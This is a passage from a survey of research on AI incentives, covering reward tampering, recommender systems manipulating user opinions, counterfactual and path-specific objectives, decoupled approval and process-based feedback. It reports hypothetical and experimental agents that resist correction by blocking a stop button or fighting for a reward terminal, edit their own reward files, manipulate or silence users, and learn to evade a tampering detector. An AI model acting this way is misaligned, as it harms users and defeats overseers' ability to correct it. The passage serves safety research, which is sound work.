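The proof that this agent has no incentive to influence its reward function makes two assumptions. The first is that the function is private, meaning that it can affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read it, the agent may gain by changing it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The second is that reward depends only on the state of the world, not on what the function is at the time. For the agent that does plan for changes, proving that its only incentive is to preserve the function requires a third assumption, that the function carries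 no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might change the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

Direct learning, as in assistance games, corresponds to the robot whose utility depends on the preference. The agent can't change the intended reward function, and it ignores sources it knows are unreliable. But it still has an incentive to get better evidence, which Everitt and colleagues warn could lead it to interrogate the user by force. Because the agent never observes the intended function, it can't learn from experience how the user's data relate to that function, so designers have to specify the relation. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

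The counterfactual version uses Armstrong's default policy. Its diagram contains two copies of most nodes, one for what happens and one for what would have happened under the default. The real outcome and the counterfactual reward function both have arrows to utility. The agent can learn from experience how users update reward functions, provided they update them the same way in both worlds.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent would learn from the user and plan for several possible goals, but it would ignore any future change to the learning process itself. The agent would then have no reason to stop the user from replacing that process if it began to cause trouble.

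None of these changes protects the information that the reward function receives. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares and can stick pictures of diamonds over its own view. If the reward function counts the diamonds in that view, the agent gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and going to the goal area. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, which the agent also needs for planning. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

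### Clicks under the user's original opinions

A recommender system shows how a fixed estimate might work in a product. Carey and colleagues consider a program that chooses posts for a social media user and is rewarded for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks. Because of this causal path, the program could have an incentive to control the user's opinions. For example, it might gain by making people more emotional if this makes their clicks easier to predict.

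The designers can't stop posts from affecting opinions, but they can change the reward. They build a model of the user's original opinions and reward the program for the clicks this model predicts. The user's opinions may still change, but no path leads from the changed opinions to the reward.

Suppose the program shows two posts in a row. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on a gardening post and a 30% chance of clicking on an angry political one, but after seeing one angry post, the user has a 90% chance of clicking on the next. Two gardening posts get 1.0 clicks on average and two angry ones get 1.2, so a program rewarded for real clicks shows the angry posts. Under the user's original opinions, the angry posts would get only 0.6 clicks, so the redesigned program shows gardening.

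This only works if the prediction model hasn't learned how posts change people. If designers train it on users who saw a long series of posts, it may learn that the second angry post usually gets a click, and then it will predict 1.2 again. To avoid this, Carey and colleagues suggest using either a model that treats posts as independent or training data from users who each saw only one post.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues use the same recommender as an example and prove the graphical tests in their final form. As with the delivery robot, a frozen model also leaves out changes that the program did not cause. If the user takes up cycling, the program gains nothing by recommending posts about bicycles until somebody updates the model.

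### Ignoring some effects and keeping others

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned the recommender's redesign into a general method. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few people would want a company to write down which beliefs its software should produce. A market price is another, because the law may forbid traders from deliberately influencing it.

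Designers divide the state of the world into a delicate part Z and the rest. They then score each action a as if Z had developed the way it would have under a default action ā:

score of a = E[U(a, Z_ā)].

The agent gets credit for everything its action does to the rest of the world, but none for what it achieves by changing Z. In the diagram, this removes the arrows into the delicate nodes from the agent's actions and from the parts of the world those actions affect, so no path leads from the decision through Z to utility.

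Designers can calculate Z_ā by simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how Z normally changes, or holding Z at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier designs are special cases. The recommender with a frozen opinion model and the agent that optimises its current reward function both hold the delicate part fixed, while counterfactual reward functions rely on a default policy. Taylor and Olah's formula for ignoring effects through one channel is also a special case, and it mostly covers single decisions.

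Nobody can observe what Z would have been, and experiments generally can't reveal it once effects extend over more than one step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. An estimate of Z that doesn't depend on the agent's action removes the incentive to manipulate Z even if the estimate is poor, though a poor estimate may lead the agent to make worse decisions.

In one experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and scores 10. The corrected agent evaluates each action as if the person will stay where they are now, so it values the short path at 0, takes the long path and scores 1.

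If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the same agent notices and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes barged the person by accident, and its average score rose to 1.43. When they added a penalty of 11 for barging, which the agent didn't know about, it averaged 0.9, while the ordinary agent scored −1. An agent like this responds to changes in the delicate part of the world but doesn't plan to cause them. An acting agent should treat a new estimate from its gathering module the same way.

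Their second experiment simulated recommenders choosing among ten types of article for ten types of user. Users became more loyal when they clicked on what they saw, and more interested in the topics they were shown. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful ones. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since winning customers through good service is legitimate. They changed only the score that decided which recommenders survived, calculating it with users' preferences as they would have been by default.

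All three ways of calculating the default slowed the drift in preferences, while reducing accuracy only a little and adding less than 15% to training time. The simulated default policy did slightly better than the other two. But preferences drifted in every run, even when recommendations were random, because the simulation made users like whatever they saw. Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part of the world, here users' preferences, can withstand unintended influence.

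### One model for learning and another for planning

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) separates learning from planning in a different way. It describes each agent with two diagrams. The "learning world" is the real environment, where the agent records what happens and learns to predict it. The "planning world" is a model that the agent builds from those predictions, with some arrows deliberately changed. At each step, the agent finds the best action in the planning world and carries it out in the real one.

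Holtman's main example is an agent with a terminal where people can type in an improved reward function. Suppose the current function counts new paperclips, and the agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to install a function that always gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. If the planning world copies the real one, making paperclips gives a reward of 10 now and at most 10 at the next step, while using the terminal gives 0 now and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at the next. Such an agent would fight people for control of the terminal even if it had only a 1% chance of winning.

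In the safer version, the designers edit the planning world so that every future reward comes from the reward function currently at the terminal. Using the terminal then earns 0 immediately and doesn't affect later rewards, so the agent makes paperclips. If somebody types in a new function, the next planning world uses that one, so the agent accepts corrections even though it never plans for them.

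Holtman had earlier built an agent for the same purpose by adding a compensation term to its reward, and the two agents behave identically. The diagrams make the result easier to check. An agent is indifferent to a variable in its planning world if replacing that variable with anything else does not change the agent's expected utility. If the agent can affect a variable but no path leads from its decisions through that variable to utility, it is guaranteed to be indifferent to the variable.

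An AI given false beliefs about its detonator could correct them when it sees new evidence. The separation also avoids this problem, because the agent's learning system predicts the real world, including the terminal, as accurately as it can, and only the planning world is false.

However, the edit protects only the terminal's signal. The planning world still contains the terminal's metal, which the agent could turn into paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a cheaper supply of scrap.

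People can also create incentives that are harder to remove. Suppose designers edit a stop button out of the planning world in the same way, so that pressing it there has no effect on the agent. The agent might still find that it could make more paperclips by threatening people into helping. If its model of people is accurate, it will predict that threats work better when nobody can reach the button, so it may still block access to it.

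In some of Holtman's simulations, the people in the planning world attack the agent because their terminal doesn't work. The agent then carries out its plans for that conflict in the real world, even though the people there have a working terminal.

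## How incentives leak back between the modules, 2020 to 2026

A causal diagram can show that an acting agent gains nothing by changing what a gathering module learns. That conclusion holds only if the diagram includes every relevant arrow and the agent predicts the effects of its actions correctly. It also does not cover how developers choose which agents to keep. A *leak* is any route by which the acting agent's objective or training again rewards it for influencing the evidence.

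### When two variables change together

In 2021, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman found an incentive leak in the recommender that Carey and colleagues had redesigned to predict clicks under the user's original opinions. Their example is a mobile game that chooses an opponent for each new player and makes money when the player buys a weapon. One trick, which they trace to a patent, is to match the new player with a stronger one who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, attributes the loss to the weapon, and buys one.

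To remove the incentive to change the player's ranking of the weapons, designers have the program predict purchases as if that ranking had not changed. The prediction still includes the match's other effects, including what the player learns about the game.

In the first version, the shop sells a wooden spoon, a longsword and the Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword of Doom. The player knows at first that the two swords are equally good. Suppose the longsword costs 5 and the flashy sword 20. Losing to either sword teaches the player that swords are useful, but losing to the flashy one also convinces them that it is better. An ordinary program picks the opponent with the flashy sword because it expects to earn 20 from that match and only 5 from the other. The redesigned program expects 5 from either match, so it might still pick that opponent by chance but gains nothing by doing so.

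In the second version, a flashy mace replaces the flashy sword at the same price. It is as good as the longsword but takes different skills. A player who loses to a mace starts to learn how to use one, so the match changes both their knowledge and their ranking. The program's data contain only two kinds of case:

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Player's ranking afterwards | Player spends |
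|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Weapons equal | 5 |
| Mace | Mace | Mace better | 20 |

To score the match against the mace, the program must predict what someone would buy if they had learned about maces but still thought the weapons equal. Its data include no such player, so two models fit the data perfectly but give different predictions. If the program uses the model that attributes purchases to the ranking, it predicts 5 and the redesign works. If it uses the model that attributes them to knowledge of maces, it predicts 20 and picks the mace, as the ordinary program would.

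More data may not help much, because players who learn about maces without changing their ranking are likely to be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The program would then choose everyone's opponents based on evidence from this artist. A tutorial that taught mace skills without a defeat would give the program better examples.

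A gathering module can have the same problem. Suppose designers freeze the delivery robot's estimate of where the user wants the parcel, but reward the robot for predicted satisfaction, which also depends on the user's tone of voice. If the robot persuades the user to choose home delivery, the user may sound more enthusiastic about it. Their tone then carries the information the designers meant to leave out, and the robot is rewarded for persuading them.

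The researchers who made the diagrams replied that an agent with no incentive to control a variable may still influence it as a side effect, especially when the variable and the agent's utility are statistically dependent. They had started using the term "instrumental control incentive" to make this distinction clearer. Armstrong thought the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the program can learn to behave as if it were deliberately changing the player's ranking.

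Both points are correct, but they concern different models. The graphical test takes the true effects of ranking and knowledge as given, while Armstrong's program has to infer them from data in which the two always change together. Armstrong's point matters more to a designer because real programs have to learn these effects.

Holtman suggested freezing the player's knowledge as well as their ranking. The program would then expect 5 from either match. But each further frozen variable also removes legitimate ways to earn money, and Holtman remarked that anyone who froze enough of them might as well choose opponents at random.

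Armstrong and Gorman preferred to build the counterfactual on a random future event, like the one that blocks the signal in Armstrong's indifference method. Nothing the agent does or knows today is correlated with such an event. They weren't sure that what would have happened under a default policy is also uncorrelated with the agent's actions and knowledge, so the leak may also affect counterfactual learning.

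### Changing people without trying to

An agent can also change people when its predictions are accurate and it gains nothing from the change. Holtman gives the example of a site that suggests five posts in a row. At each suggestion, the user either clicks or leaves. There is a 50% chance that they click on a post about cats. There is a 40% chance that they click on a first post about pandas, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post.

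Five cat posts get 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97 clicks on average. Five panda posts get an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2, because anyone who clicks the first also clicks the other four. A program that ignores this change of opinion gives every panda post a 40% chance of a click and calculates an average of 0.66 clicks for the five.

| Posts | Expected clicks, counting the change of opinion | Expected clicks, ignoring it |
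|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

The ordinary planner therefore shows pandas, while the redesigned one shows cats and gets about one fewer click per user. Holtman calls the redesigned planner myopic because it does less to change opinions than one that maximised clicks would.

This protects users only if cats are more popular at first. If the first panda post had a 51% chance of a click, the redesigned program would expect 1.00 clicks from pandas and 0.97 from cats, so it would show pandas. Users would become as fond of pandas as they would under the ordinary planner. Holtman also points out that if every available post changes people's opinions, the program will change those opinions whichever post it picks.

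Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "stable" if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. In their example of an unstable case, a user would find radicalising material more interesting than anything else on offer, so a recommender built only to match the user's present interests would radicalise them. They think political preferences may be fairly stable, since these already withstand pressure from many sides. Stability is a matter of degree and can be judged only from evidence, though one bad example is enough to show that something is unstable.

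Designers could instead reward the program for keeping people's opinions as they are, but this would give it an incentive to shield people from good arguments.

The redesigned program also needs to know each user's original opinions. Holtman doubts that a site could work these out from one person's clicks, so it would have to combine data from many users. Carey and colleagues proposed using only people who had each seen a single post, but this would leave much less data and probably make the recommendations worse.

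Nothing rewards a side effect of this kind at first, so it isn't a leak unless developers later favour the programs that cause it.

### Selection across rounds of training

Developers often train several versions of a system, keep the best and train again. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how this affects a program meant to maximize only its present score. They call an incentive "hidden" if the program would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. For example, a recommender judged on accuracy would do better if unpredictable users left the site, but it does not learn to act on this if training scores each recommendation separately. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even if the scoring rule stays the same.

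The method they tested most is population-based training, which trains many programs side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
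|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A program that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperation stands for anything that gives up present reward to make the future easier, such as steering a user towards predictable tastes. The researchers set the programs to count only the current reward, so a program passes the test by defecting.

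Programs trained on their own almost always passed. Under population-based training they often failed, especially in large populations with frequent selection. After the first round, a program that always defects gets −0.5 each round because its previous defection lowers its current payoff, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Selection therefore tends to copy the cooperator, although no program ever received a reward for planning ahead.

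In one control experiment, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer training loop that maximised the total reward over one or more rounds. Programs cooperated only when this total covered more than one round, so judging programs over a longer period can reveal the incentive even without population-based training.

The other cause is that cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards, because a program that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago. The researchers tested a Q-learner that had no outer loop and gave no weight to future rewards, and it still ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. This required a contrived start, with one false memory of a bad result from defecting. Without it, the Q-learner always defected.

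In a second test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess is zero for both. If it guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. A guess of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round. Under ordinary training, the program again did not act on the incentive to make later rounds easier, but under population-based training with large populations it often did.

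The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every step. As a result, a program that cooperates takes the loss while a rival gets the benefit. Swapping brought both tests close to their normal results, although programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time in populations of ten with selection after every round.

It didn't work in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. They trained 20 recommenders in each of 20 runs and selected for accuracy. Selection made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, selection increased these changes only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests that less accurate recommenders couldn't exploit the incentive.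 Farquhar and colleagues later used the same simulated news service for their own recommender experiment.

Context swapping has two weaknesses, according to Farquhar and colleagues. Each program eventually returns to an environment it has already changed, so swapping weakens the incentive but does not remove it. The environments also become less alike, so what works in one may not work in another. When they repeated the simulation, swapping at first slowed learning, which also slowed the drift in users' preferences. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences drifted further than they did without swapping. Their own method, which bases the selection score on users' default preferences, worked better.

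The training method also affects how agents react to supervision. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) found that Q-learning ignores a supervisor's interventions, while methods that select policies by total reward learn to get around them.

Fixing a separated system's estimate of human preferences is not enough if developers keep refreshing the estimate and comparing the results. Suppose a company runs many delivery robots, each using estimates that stay fixed for a month, and copies the highest scorers each month. Home deliveries are worth 1, office deliveries are worth 0.9, and 60% of customers want home delivery. A robot that delivers to the right places averages 0.96.

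One robot happens to chat to its customers about how convenient home delivery is. This month, the habit only lowers its score, by 0.01 per delivery. By next month, all its customers have come to prefer home delivery, the gathering module has updated its estimates, and the robot averages 0.99. The company copies the robot, and the habit spreads. No robot planned this, and a diagram of any one month would show no incentive for it.

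This leak occurs only if the estimate is refreshed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, makes a similar assumption about real feeds. In its model, a recommender underestimates someone's interest in a category and shows them too little of it. Temporarily boosting that category has lasting effects only if the recommender's next update includes the person's responses. In this case the update corrects a mistake, but a taste created by the boost would enter the estimate in the same way. Developers who exclude such responses keep out both the correction and the created taste, and their estimates become out of date.

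### When the modules share a goal

A gathering module that learns from results can pass an incentive to an acting agent whose own diagram shows none. The standard example is an actor-critic system, in which one program, the critic, scores every available action, and another, the actor, picks one. The actor is trained to pick actions that the critic scores highly, and the critic is trained to match its scores to the rewards that follow.

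Suppose the actor chooses between Holtman's cat posts and panda posts. The critic learns from experience to score the cat posts 0.97 and the panda posts 2. The actor picks the panda posts, which get the system extra clicks by changing the user's opinions. But the critic fixed both scores before the actor chose, so no causal path leads from the actor's choice through the user's opinions to the actor's score. Everitt, Fox and colleagues observe in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state of the world, although it does not meet the single-agent criterion for an instrumental control incentive.

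Treating the critic as the only agent doesn't help. *Discovering Agents* (2022) reports that Paul Christiano used a diagram of this kind in 2019 to question whether incentive analysis was reliable at all. The diagram implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, which is clearly wrong. The paper answers that the correct diagram has two agents, so the single-agent test doesn't apply. A suitable test would have to capture the actor and critic's combined influence.

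That answer saves the theory, but designers must check that nothing else in the system adapts before they rely on the single-agent test. A gathering module that keeps learning does adapt. If it learns to predict how satisfied people will be after the acting agent has dealt with them, it acts as the critic. Decoupled approval, a training method that asks for feedback on a different action from the one the agent takes, is meant to break this link.

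A *multi-agent influence diagram* gives each agent its own decision and utility nodes. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) defines a causal game as such a diagram that remains a valid causal model whatever strategies the agents choose. Analysts can use it to work out what happens when someone changes a variable from outside, and to find equilibria, where no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) proposes, for future work, testing whether an agent has a given incentive in any rational outcome of the game, because existing incentive tests covered only one agent making one decision.

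Even without a general test, drawing both agents reveals a simple mistake. Suppose the delivery robot's gathering module chooses how to phrase its question, and the designers reward it with whatever the robot scores. The module's diagram contains the path

question → answer → estimate → destination → robot's score → module's score.

With a neutral question, the average score is 0.96. If a leading question such as "Home, as usual?" always gets a yes, the average rises to 1. The module therefore gains 0.04 by steering the user, as much as the undivided robot gained by forcing the answer. The robot's diagram still shows no incentive, because the estimate is fixed before the robot acts. To remove this leak, designers must stop basing the module's reward on the robot's success, and then check what the new reward encourages.

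### When the modules share a network

Developers might also build both modules into one neural network and train them together. Training adjusts the network's internal settings to improve its total score. If that score includes the acting agent's reward, training can distort the estimate of human preferences even though neither module plans anything.

Suppose the module gives home delivery a probability p. The system draws a destination from this estimate, and the robot delivers there. Its expected reward is then

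1 × p + 0.9 × (1 − p) = 0.9 + 0.1p,

which rises with p. The module also gets a standard score for accuracy, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the user's actual answer. If 60% of users say "home", accuracy alone is best at p = 0.6. Training on both together maximises

0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p) + w(0.9 + 0.1p),

where w is the weight on the robot's reward. With w = 1, the best p is about 0.62, and with w = 10 it is about 0.77. The users have not changed their minds, but the module now overstates how many of them want the easier delivery. If the module also chooses the questions, the same pressure will favour questions that lead people to say "home".

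Developers can prevent the robot's reward from adjusting the module's output directly. But if the two modules share earlier layers of the network, training the robot still changes the information that reaches the module. Separate networks prevent this, but they have to learn some things twice. Even with separate networks, the robot's reward influences which module is used if developers choose between pairs of networks by the robot's score.

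### Other people's gathering modules

An agent whose own source of evidence is protected may still have an incentive to interfere with another agent's. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) gives the example of two people who want different mixtures of two vaccines. Each has an AI assistant that learns what to make from its own user's feedback. One assistant can poison the other's user, who then gives no feedback. The second assistant therefore never learns what its user wants, and the vaccines it makes may suit the first user better.

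In the diagram, a path leads from the first assistant's action to the other user's feedback, then to the other assistant's choice, and finally to the first user's reward. Even a perfect gathering module for the first assistant does not remove this path. Ward defines an agent as having a manipulation incentive if its best strategy influences another player's action in a way that makes that player worse off. The influence must remain however the other players respond.

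Ward's remedy is to build every assistant with a "shared value prior", the assumption that all people want similar things. The other user's statements are then evidence about what the first assistant's own user wants, so the assistant may gain more by listening to the other user than by silencing them. For example, if silencing the other user is worth 0.2 to the assistant and hearing them is worth 0.3, the assistant listens.

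The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this is temporary at best. Once the assistant has learned most of what it can, listening to the other user may be worth only 0.1, and silencing them becomes the better option. Ward had acknowledged this problem and also noted that people's values may not be similar, and that the assistant may interrogate the other user to extract as much information as possible.

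The remedy also conflicts with the strictest forms of separation, because it works by making evidence valuable to the acting agent, and those designs set that value to zero. An agent that gains nothing from evidence lacks this reason to leave the other user alone. Its designers would need another way to cut the path, such as treating other people's feedback as one of the delicate parts of the world that Farquhar and colleagues exclude from an agent's reward.

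One agent can also ruin another's evidence by manipulating people. Ward proves that if a manipulator can make people behave in any way it likes, and doesn't care which person behaves in which way, their behaviour reveals nothing about what they want. The same problem arises when nobody has been manipulated but the observer can't rule it out, so a gathering module needs some assurance that nobody has tampered with the people it gathers evidence from.

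### When the agent can reach the module

The most direct leak occurs when the acting agent can rewrite the gathering module's output. Suppose the module stores its estimate, "office", in a file that the delivery robot can edit. If the robot's score depends on the file's contents after the delivery, the robot gets 0.9 for going to the office and 1 for changing the file to "home" and going there.

The designers might impose a penalty of 0.5 for editing the file, which would reduce the reward for the second option to 0.5. But if the penalty code is in the same file, the robot can delete it and still earn 1. Farquhar and colleagues call such rewards "unenforceable" because a modified reward function may no longer penalize the agent for modifying it.

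As in the designs against reward tampering, the robot gains nothing from the edit if it scores each plan by the current estimate. The same method works against false inputs, such as a recording of the user saying "home" that the robot plays into the module's microphone. But this protects only the robot's planning. If developers later select robots by the scores they actually received, those that edited the file will look best.

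Restricting access also helps, and how strong the restrictions must be depends on the agent's incentives. Farquhar and colleagues borrow a distinction from computer security between safety (protection against ordinary behaviour) and security (protection against deliberate attack). Making people type a command before they delete their files prevents accidents but wouldn't stop an intruder, while requiring a password helps with both.

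If the acting agent has nothing to gain from the module's files, the designers need only the first kind of protection, which stops the agent from damaging the files by accident or taking the hardware for parts. If any of the other leaks is open, the designers need the second kind, which has to withstand an agent that may be very good at finding ways in.

| Condition that opens the leak | What blocks it | What remains difficult |
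|---|---|---|
| A frozen variable is correlated with one the agent may still use | Freeze both, or collect data in which they vary separately | Each frozen variable removes legitimate options |
| The best action for people's present preferences also changes them | Remove such actions from the agent's choices | Somebody has to identify them, since no incentive test will |
| Developers refresh the estimates and select agents by later results | Calculate the selection score from default preferences | Estimating those preferences |
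| The module learns to predict results that the agent has influenced | Collect feedback that the agent's action can't affect | The single-agent test doesn't detect this |
| The module's reward depends on the agent's success | Reward the module separately | The new reward may have faults of its own |
| Both modules share a network | Train separate networks | Developers may still select pairs by the agent's score |
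| The agent gains from changing what another system learns | Exclude effects through other people's feedback from its reward | Predicting that feedback without the agent's influence |
| The agent can alter the module's inputs, files or code | Score plans by the estimate already in force, and restrict access | Accidents, and later selection by actual scores |

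## Separating feedback from action in trained systems, 2020 to 2026

Developers usually train a neural network by letting it act, collecting feedback, and adjusting it so that actions with good feedback become more likely. They seldom give it a written objective to plan with. Separation therefore depends on which feedback they use to train which action. If they train an earlier action on people's later satisfaction, training will favour actions that make people easier to satisfy, even though nobody wrote down that goal. Several teams have tried to prevent this, starting from the idea that people should judge actions instead of results.

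### Agents that follow approval

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he imagines an agent, Arthur, who works for a person, Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The first remedy for the delivery robot could take this form.

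The drawback is that Arthur does only what looks good to both him and Hugh. In chess, he plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if Arthur could find better ones. Christiano hoped to make up for this by improving the imagined overseer. Because Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, Arthur can predict what Hugh would say after hours of thought, with assistants and powerful computers, about decisions too small for anyone to check in practice.

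Arthur takes the future into account only through Hugh's ratings, so their scale matters. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give −1,000 to crossing a bridge that collapses, the expected rating falls to 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 and Arthur stays off it.

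Christiano expected mistakes in this design to do less damage than mistakes in an agent's goal. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur works carelessly too but doesn't pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. Christiano was less sure that anyone could build a capable agent of this kind without goal-directed parts.

In one version, Arthur learns from examples. Hugh can later rate any action for any past moment, including actions Arthur didn't take. Ordinary training collects ratings only of actions the agent has just taken, and an action may influence its own rating before the rating is given.

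### Asking about one action while taking another

*Decoupled approval* deals with this problem by drawing two actions at each step. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, describe the procedure:

1. The agent's policy draws an action a, which the agent carries out.
2. The same policy independently draws a second action k, and the agent asks the supervisor about that one.
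3. The supervisor rates k, and the agent receives the rating, possibly corrupted by the effects of a.
4. Training makes k more likely if the rating is high and less likely if it is low. It doesn't adjust a.

Suppose a robot can either deliver a parcel or press a button that adds 10 to the next rating. Its supervisor rates delivering the parcel 1 and pressing the button 0. The robot currently does each half the time.

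| Action taken | Action asked about | True rating | Rating received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | Deliver | 1 | 1 |
| Deliver | Press button | 0 | 0 |
| Press button | Deliver | 1 | 11 |
| Press button | Press button | 0 | 10 |

In ordinary training on approval, the question is always about the action taken, so only the first and last rows occur. Pressing the button gets 10 and delivering gets 1, so the robot learns to press the button. With decoupling, all four rows are equally likely. Questions about delivering get an average rating of 6, and questions about the button get 5. The button raises both averages by 5, so delivering is still ahead by 1, as in the true ratings.

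The proof for policy gradients, a standard way of training neural networks by reinforcement, follows the same reasoning. Let δ(k) be the true rating of k and c the amount added by tampering. The average adjustment to the network's settings θ is proportional to

E[(δ(k) + c) · ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) · ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k)].

Here ∇ log π(k) is the direction in which to change θ to make k more likely. The last term splits into a product because c depends on the action taken, which the policy drew independently of k. The second factor of this product is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so the pushes towards each of them cancel on average. That leaves the adjustment the network would have received from honest ratings. A single round can still move θ in the wrong direction, as in the last row of the table.

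This depends on the tampering adding the same amount whatever the question. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own ratings. Suppose the button adds 10 only when the question is about the button. If the robot presses it with probability q, questions about it get an average of 10q, while questions about delivering get 1. Training then favours the button whenever q is above 0.1. Below that, it still pushes the robot towards delivering, which fits the researchers' suspicion that the method can tolerate such actions while they are rare. No training rule could cope with every kind of tampering, because an action that replaces all feedback with a constant leaves nothing to learn from.

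The second assumption is that supervisors can rate an action accurately, taking its long-term effects into account. Decoupling makes this harder because they have to imagine the consequences of an action the agent didn't take.

### Apples, blocks and a tampering detector

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two movable blocks represents the agent's current feedback. An agent that pushes a block changes its own feedback. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

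| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning on approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning with decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient with decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
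| Ordinary reinforcement learning with feedback it can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough measure of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Agents trained with decoupled policy gradients did so no more often. But the largest improvement came before decoupling, from switching to approval and training each action only on its own rating. Agents trained that way didn't seek out the blocks, and tampered only when their route to the apples passed close to the blocks. Decoupling then removed most of the remaining tampering above the accidental rate.

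The Q-learning version needs an extra correction because it updates its estimates for some actions more often than for others. Without the correction, tampering rose from 12% to 19%.

Punishing tampering can teach an agent to evade the detector. When the researchers tested the detector on an agent that hadn't trained against it, it caught every episode with tampering. An agent that did train against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

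These conditions favoured approval, as the gridworld had favoured counterfactual learning. The ratings came from a neural network that the researchers trained on the true rewards, and each agent trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

### Feedback on the process

By 2022 the same idea had reached language models. Outcome-based feedback scores the final result of a series of steps, while process-based feedback scores each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, argue that process-based feedback removes a reason to tamper. They imagine an assistant that deals with the same user many times. If developers train it on the user's total satisfaction, it may steer the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If they train each action on the user's rating of that action, an action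 may still change the user's preferences, but the change doesn't affect that action's rating, so training doesn't reward the assistant for causing it.

The alternative is to keep outcome-based scores and penalise any manipulation that developers notice. Uesato and colleagues point out that effects on users can be hard to observe, and ask how anyone would determine whether a system influences user preferences. Developers may therefore miss the subtler cases. The same difficulty affects Uesato and colleagues' own proposal, process-based feedback, because it's hard to confirm that it reduces these effects without measuring them in real users.

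They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on school math word problems, where a user's preferences play no part. The model gave a wrong final answer 23.5% of the time when trained on final answers alone and 22.3% when trained on human worked solutions. When the final answer was right, the reasoning still contained a mistake in 19.8% of cases after training on final answers and 11.4% after training on worked solutions. In one solution, a model trained on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right total. The graders often disagreed. Counting only mistakes that both graders found lowers the rates to 7.9% and 4.8%, and counting any that either found raises them to 31.7% and 18.0%.

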